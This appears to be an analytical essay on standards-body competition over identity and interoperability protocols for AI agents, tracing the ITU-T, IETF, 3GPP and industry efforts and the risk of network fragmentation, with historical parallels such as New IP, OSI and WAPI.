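New IP's backers argued that IP tries to deliver packets but doesn't guarantee delivery, which is not good enough for remote surgery or holographic calls. A New IP packet could carry instructions, such as a deadline for its arrival. Addresses could vary in length, so a small sensor could use a short one, and the network would have stronger built-in checks on who was sending. The backers also expected satellite, factory and other networks to diverge, and presented New IP as a way to connect them and so cure fragmentation.

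The IETF answered in March 2020 that it had seen no evidence that the existing protocols couldn't evolve to meet these needs. Its own groups were already working on guaranteed delivery times. It warned that wholesale replacement would create separate networks that could not easily exchange traffic with the rest of the Internet. The Internet Society, RIPE NCC (which hands out IP addresses in Europe and the Middle East) and several Western governments also objected. That month the *Financial Times* reported that the design might let a central part of the network cut off an address. Huawei replied that its aims were purely technical. The published material was too vague to show which was right.

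By the end of 2020, the study groups that would have done the work had declined it. Some of the ideas returned under other names, including "IPv6+", which Chinese participants promoted at an ITU development conference in Kigali in June 2022. IPv6+ was much less ambitious, since it extends the current protocol.

New IP failed because the ITU-T works by consensus and enough members opposed it, so nobody learned whether it would have split the Internet. It is still a good example of forum shopping, the practice of taking a proposal to the body most likely to approve it. Huawei's engineers were active in the IETF, but they would have had to persuade other engineers there that IP could not be extended. States have more say in the ITU-T, and Chinese organisations submit the most proposals there.

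Western companies also look for a more receptive standards body when one rejects their proposals. Those that wanted to keep decrypting traffic in their data centres went to ETSI after the IETF turned them down. For AI agents, 3GPP will probably be most receptive to an operator-run register, and the IETF to anonymous credentials.

New IP is an imperfect guide to the present dispute, though. It would have replaced a layer that worked, whereas no standards body yet has an established standard for identifying agents, so the complaint that the ITU is duplicating finished work is much weaker here.

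### Study Group 17 writes to the IETF

An earlier letter to the IETF's leaders, from ITU-T Study Group 17 (2025), shared the report of a July workshop on AI security, described agents as a new topic and asked for a response by 1 December. The group's letter of 26 June 2026 went much further. It asked the IETF, by 31 August, to:

- draw up a table that maps the IETF's work on agents onto Study Group 17's, to show where they overlap;
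- agree on a "common identity stack" for agents and humans, with the ITU-T's draft X.dpidm-aAI as the first candidate;
- propose ways to align the leadership of the two organisations;
- let Study Group 17 present its work in Vienna, including at any session meant to create a new group on agents.

The table would be useful and would take little effort to produce. As the letter points out, only the IETF's steering group knows the IETF's work well enough to draw it up.

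The common stack is a bigger commitment. According to ITU-T's *Terminology and design guidelines for Agentic AI identity management*, X.dpidm-aAI is due in December 2027 and follows the traditional approval process. The IETF could spend a year fitting its protocols to the draft, and a single government could then block the draft's approval.

Aligning the leaderships would also be awkward, because a committee made up mostly of volunteers chosen by lot picks the IETF's leaders, while member states appoint the chairs of ITU-T study groups. Access is another problem. Study Group 17 attached six documents that only people with an ITU account can open, although its chair offered IETF participants free invitations to its closed meetings.

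The IETF replied on 1 September, a day after the deadline, according to the ITU's correspondence record (2026). The ITU filed the reply, the IETF's *LS/i/r on Agentic AI, prior and after the SG17 5th plenary* (2026), among the papers for Study Group 17's September meeting. Again, only account holders can read it, so it is unclear which requests the IETF accepted.

The IETF's next steps suggest that it kept its own division of labour. WIMSE adopted the AIMS draft that same month, and in October DAWN's charter left agents' identities to other groups. Neither step points to a stack shared with the ITU.

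The two bodies can cooperate on narrower matters. After participants in an IETF session in Vienna discussed Study Group 17's draft on parental controls, the study group sent follow-up questions on 30 July and had an answer by 4 September, according to a second ITU record (2026).

Cooperation between the IETF and the ITU-T has also failed badly before. In 2008 they agreed that the IETF would adapt MPLS, a method of steering packets, for operators' long-distance networks, but they then disagreed about the tools for detecting faults. In 2012 the ITU-T approved two incompatible sets of tools, one based on the IETF's design and another that Chinese operators already used widely. Both bodies had promised to coordinate, but neither could make companies abandon equipment they had bought.

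### Overlap within the ITU and the IETF

Like Study Group 17, ITU-T's Study Group 11, which deals with signalling, is working on agents. In March 2026 it began a report on how agents on a network should collaborate. Study Group 11's *LS on the initiation of new Technical Report QSTR.ACC* (2026), its notice to the IETF, lists a survey of existing agent protocols among the planned report's contents. Three of the four contacts for responses work for China Telecom or China Mobile.

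Study Group 21, which covers multimedia, has its own Recommendation on agent interoperability, F.748.93. In August the Ukrainian company Management Company Elixir drafted a reply about it for Study Group 17 to send to Study Group 21 (*Proposed reply to SG21 liaison statement on Recommendation ITU-T F.748.93* (2026)). The ITU's new focus group on trust and identity also has interoperability on its agenda, along with a roadmap for future standards (CADE, *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents*).

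The IETF had a similar problem. Lombardo recalls that at its Montreal meeting every working group seemed to view agents differently: WIMSE as workloads, OAuth as holders of tokens, and Web Bot Auth as visitors to websites. AIMS was partly an attempt to bring these views together, but its signatures still differ from Web Bot Auth's.

### The Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha

The ITU's member states could have settled some of this at their Plenipotentiary Conference, which sets the organisation's priorities every four years. It met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions.

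*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the states agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, support the development of international standards, and help developing countries build skills. The announced priorities do not mention agents or give the ITU the lead on AI standards, but they give its study groups political support to continue. The ITU's secretary-general had asked for more money for AI work before the conference (ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*).

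Resolution 214, adopted in 2022, guides the ITU's work on AI, and six proposals to change it reached Doha. Anthony Rutkowski opposes the American proposal in *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece on CircleID. He writes that the proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" in the text with "super intelligence" and barred the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation or ethics. He considers a joint proposal from China, India and Viet Nam modest. The announced priorities still refer to AI technologies, so the change of wording probably failed. It is unclear whether any part of the proposed ban survived, because the ITU restricts the provisional Final Acts to authorised users.

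States also disagreed over the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on cross-border telecoms. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* describes an African proposal, filed two days before the opening, to change how the ITU reviews the treaty. Some states wanted to renegotiate it and others wanted to end the reviews. At the last renegotiation, in Dubai in 2012, 89 states signed the new text and 55 did not, largely because of provisions touching on the Internet. The closing announcement doesn't explain how the dispute ended this time.

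This treaty matters for agents because, unlike a Recommendation, it could bind states. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposes new negotiations for roughly that reason, as well as "alternative network models" that would centralise control over routing and addresses in the ITU. It accepts ITU studies of AI if they stay within the ITU's technical remit and don't duplicate other bodies' work. The Internet Society is the IETF's parent organisation, so it has an institutional interest in where this work happens, but its worry about a split is reasonable after Dubai.

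### Agent protocols from outside

While these bodies negotiate, companies are connecting agents with protocols that none of the three wrote. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it within months. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. MCP moved there in December, by which time Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers. Maintainers of a protocol at the Linux Foundation can publish a new version without waiting for a steering group or a plenary.

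The Personal Agent Protocol comes from Meta and Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for companies. Meta could spread a protocol quickly because it runs Muse, the busiest agent in October.

The OpenID Foundation wrote OpenID Connect, the method behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. In a 2025 white paper on agents, it concluded that existing tools work well within one company but leave gaps when agents act across several. ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026) invited the foundation to join the ITU's focus group and asked for an answer by 30 September, but the ITU's record of the exchange lists no reply.

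The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) hosts a community group on agent protocols and another that is developing WebMCP, a way for a web page to offer functions directly to an agent in the browser. A hotel could use WebMCP to give the traveller's agent a "book a room" function, so the agent would not have to guess which button to press. Community groups can't issue W3C standards, though their drafts sometimes become the basis for standards.

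China is also preparing national standards for connecting agents, which risks fragmentation because a large home market can sustain a separate standard. China tried to impose its own standard in 2003, when it ordered makers of Wi-Fi equipment to use a Chinese security method, WAPI. The order would have forced foreign companies to work with the Chinese firms that held the details of the method. China dropped the deadline the next year after American objections. Many phones sold in China later supported both WAPI and the international method, so manufacturers bore the extra cost and users could still connect abroad.

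### Can a formal body catch up?

Standards bodies have lost this kind of competition before. In the 1980s, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the ITU's predecessor designed OSI, a complete set of network protocols. From 1990, the American government required its agencies to buy OSI products. But the Internet's protocols already worked and often came free with computers, so agencies kept using them, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

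A formal body can take over a successful product if the product's owner wants it to. Netscape built SSL, the first widely used encryption for websites, and the IETF turned it into TLS in 1999. Google used its transport protocol QUIC in Chrome for years before the IETF published a standard version in 2021. The IETF changed the design substantially, replacing Google's encryption with TLS 1.3, and Google moved to the new version. Netscape and Google both gained, because other companies were more willing to use a protocol that a competitor didn't control.

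MCP and A2A need such a move less because they already have a neutral home in the Linux Foundation. This is a serious problem for agentproto, whose supporters have to persuade users of both protocols to rebuild on something new. It is less serious for agent identification. MCP relies on OAuth for permissions, so the IETF can affect thousands of MCP servers by changing OAuth, without having to compete with MCP. The IETF probably has its best chance of setting rules for agents through components like this, which the popular protocols already use.

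A government can also require a standard for products that are already on sale. The OSI case suggests that this works poorly if the required standard does the job less well than what people have.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that early variety is a way to experiment. Nobody knows yet whether agents will mostly drive browsers or call dedicated interfaces, and a single standard adopted in 2025 would probably have been wrong about something. Mobile networks varied for a long time before they converged. In the 2000s, many American phones used a family of standards called CDMA and could not connect in most of Europe, and in 2009 China's largest operator launched another system. The operators using these systems all moved to 3GPP's 4G. But convergence took more than a decade, and operators had a strong reason to want it, because they earned money from roaming and wanted cheap phones.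 A hotel that already gets enough bookings from human guests has much less reason to push for a single agent identifier.

Another reply is that the bodies work on different layers and so compete less than their names suggest. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than she thinks people expect. Within the IETF, for example, AI Preferences and Web Bot Auth deal with different problems, and a site might well want both.

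Layering works well for functions with a clear boundary, such as encryption, but agent identity lacks one because operators, websites and auditors each need an identifier for a different purpose. Each standards body can reasonably treat the identifier as part of its own layer, and several have done so.

3GPP's relationship with the IETF gives more cause for optimism. 3GPP built phone calls over 4G and 5G on SIP, the IETF's protocol for setting up calls. Inside a 5G core network, the functions communicate over HTTP, protect the connection with TLS and use OAuth to control which services each function may request from another. If 3GPP cites IETF agent protocols in 2027, the traveller's agent could use the same software with her operator and a hotel.

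Citing a protocol doesn't always prevent fragmentation. Operators needed features that ordinary SIP lacked, such as a way to tell the home network which network a roaming phone was visiting, so 3GPP had the IETF document a set of extra fields for mobile networks. A general-purpose SIP phone doesn't work on a mobile operator's voice service without them. An agent protocol could similarly end up with a common core and an operators' version that few websites support.

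### Would network controls drive states apart?

A stronger form of the objection is that control itself causes fragmentation. If a foreign body could revoke the identifiers of a country's agents, the country would want its own issuer. It might then order its networks to accept only locally registered agents, and other states might respond in kind.

Something close to this happened with website certificates in 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, sanctions led Western certificate authorities to stop serving some Russian organisations, whose sites could no longer prove their identity to browsers. Russia set up a state certificate authority. Yandex's browser accepts the authority's certificates, but Chrome and Firefox do not. The certificate format and the encryption protocol stayed the same, but each side now trusts a different list of issuers.

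The outcome was different for the domain name system in the same weeks. Ukraine asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, to revoke Russia's top-level domains. ICANN refused on the grounds that it had to remain neutral, and Russia stayed in the common system. States are less likely to leave a system with a central point of control if whoever holds that control reliably declines to use it. But that restraint would be hard to promise for agent identifiers, since people want them largely so that someone can cut off a harmful agent.

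States that want more control have mostly not built separate protocols. China filters foreign websites on a network that runs on ordinary IP, and Russia installed filtering equipment in its operators' networks under a 2019 law. Both kept the shared standards, which give them cheap equipment and a connection to foreign customers. Lawful interception also counts against the simple form of the claim. 3GPP put this strong control into every generation of mobile network, and rival countries use the same specifications because each applies them under its own law.

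The likelihood of a split therefore depends mostly on who can revoke an identifier. Web Bot Auth has no central issuer for a state to fear, although a few security companies could come to fill that role. A register in each operator's network would be under national control, so a state would have little reason to leave the common standard, but its agents might still have trouble abroad. The home operator would have to vouch for the traveller's agent in Portugal, and Portuguese law might require information that her own country forbids the operator to share. A worldwide register with one administrator would avoid that problem, but any state that distrusted the administrator would have a reason to build its own register.
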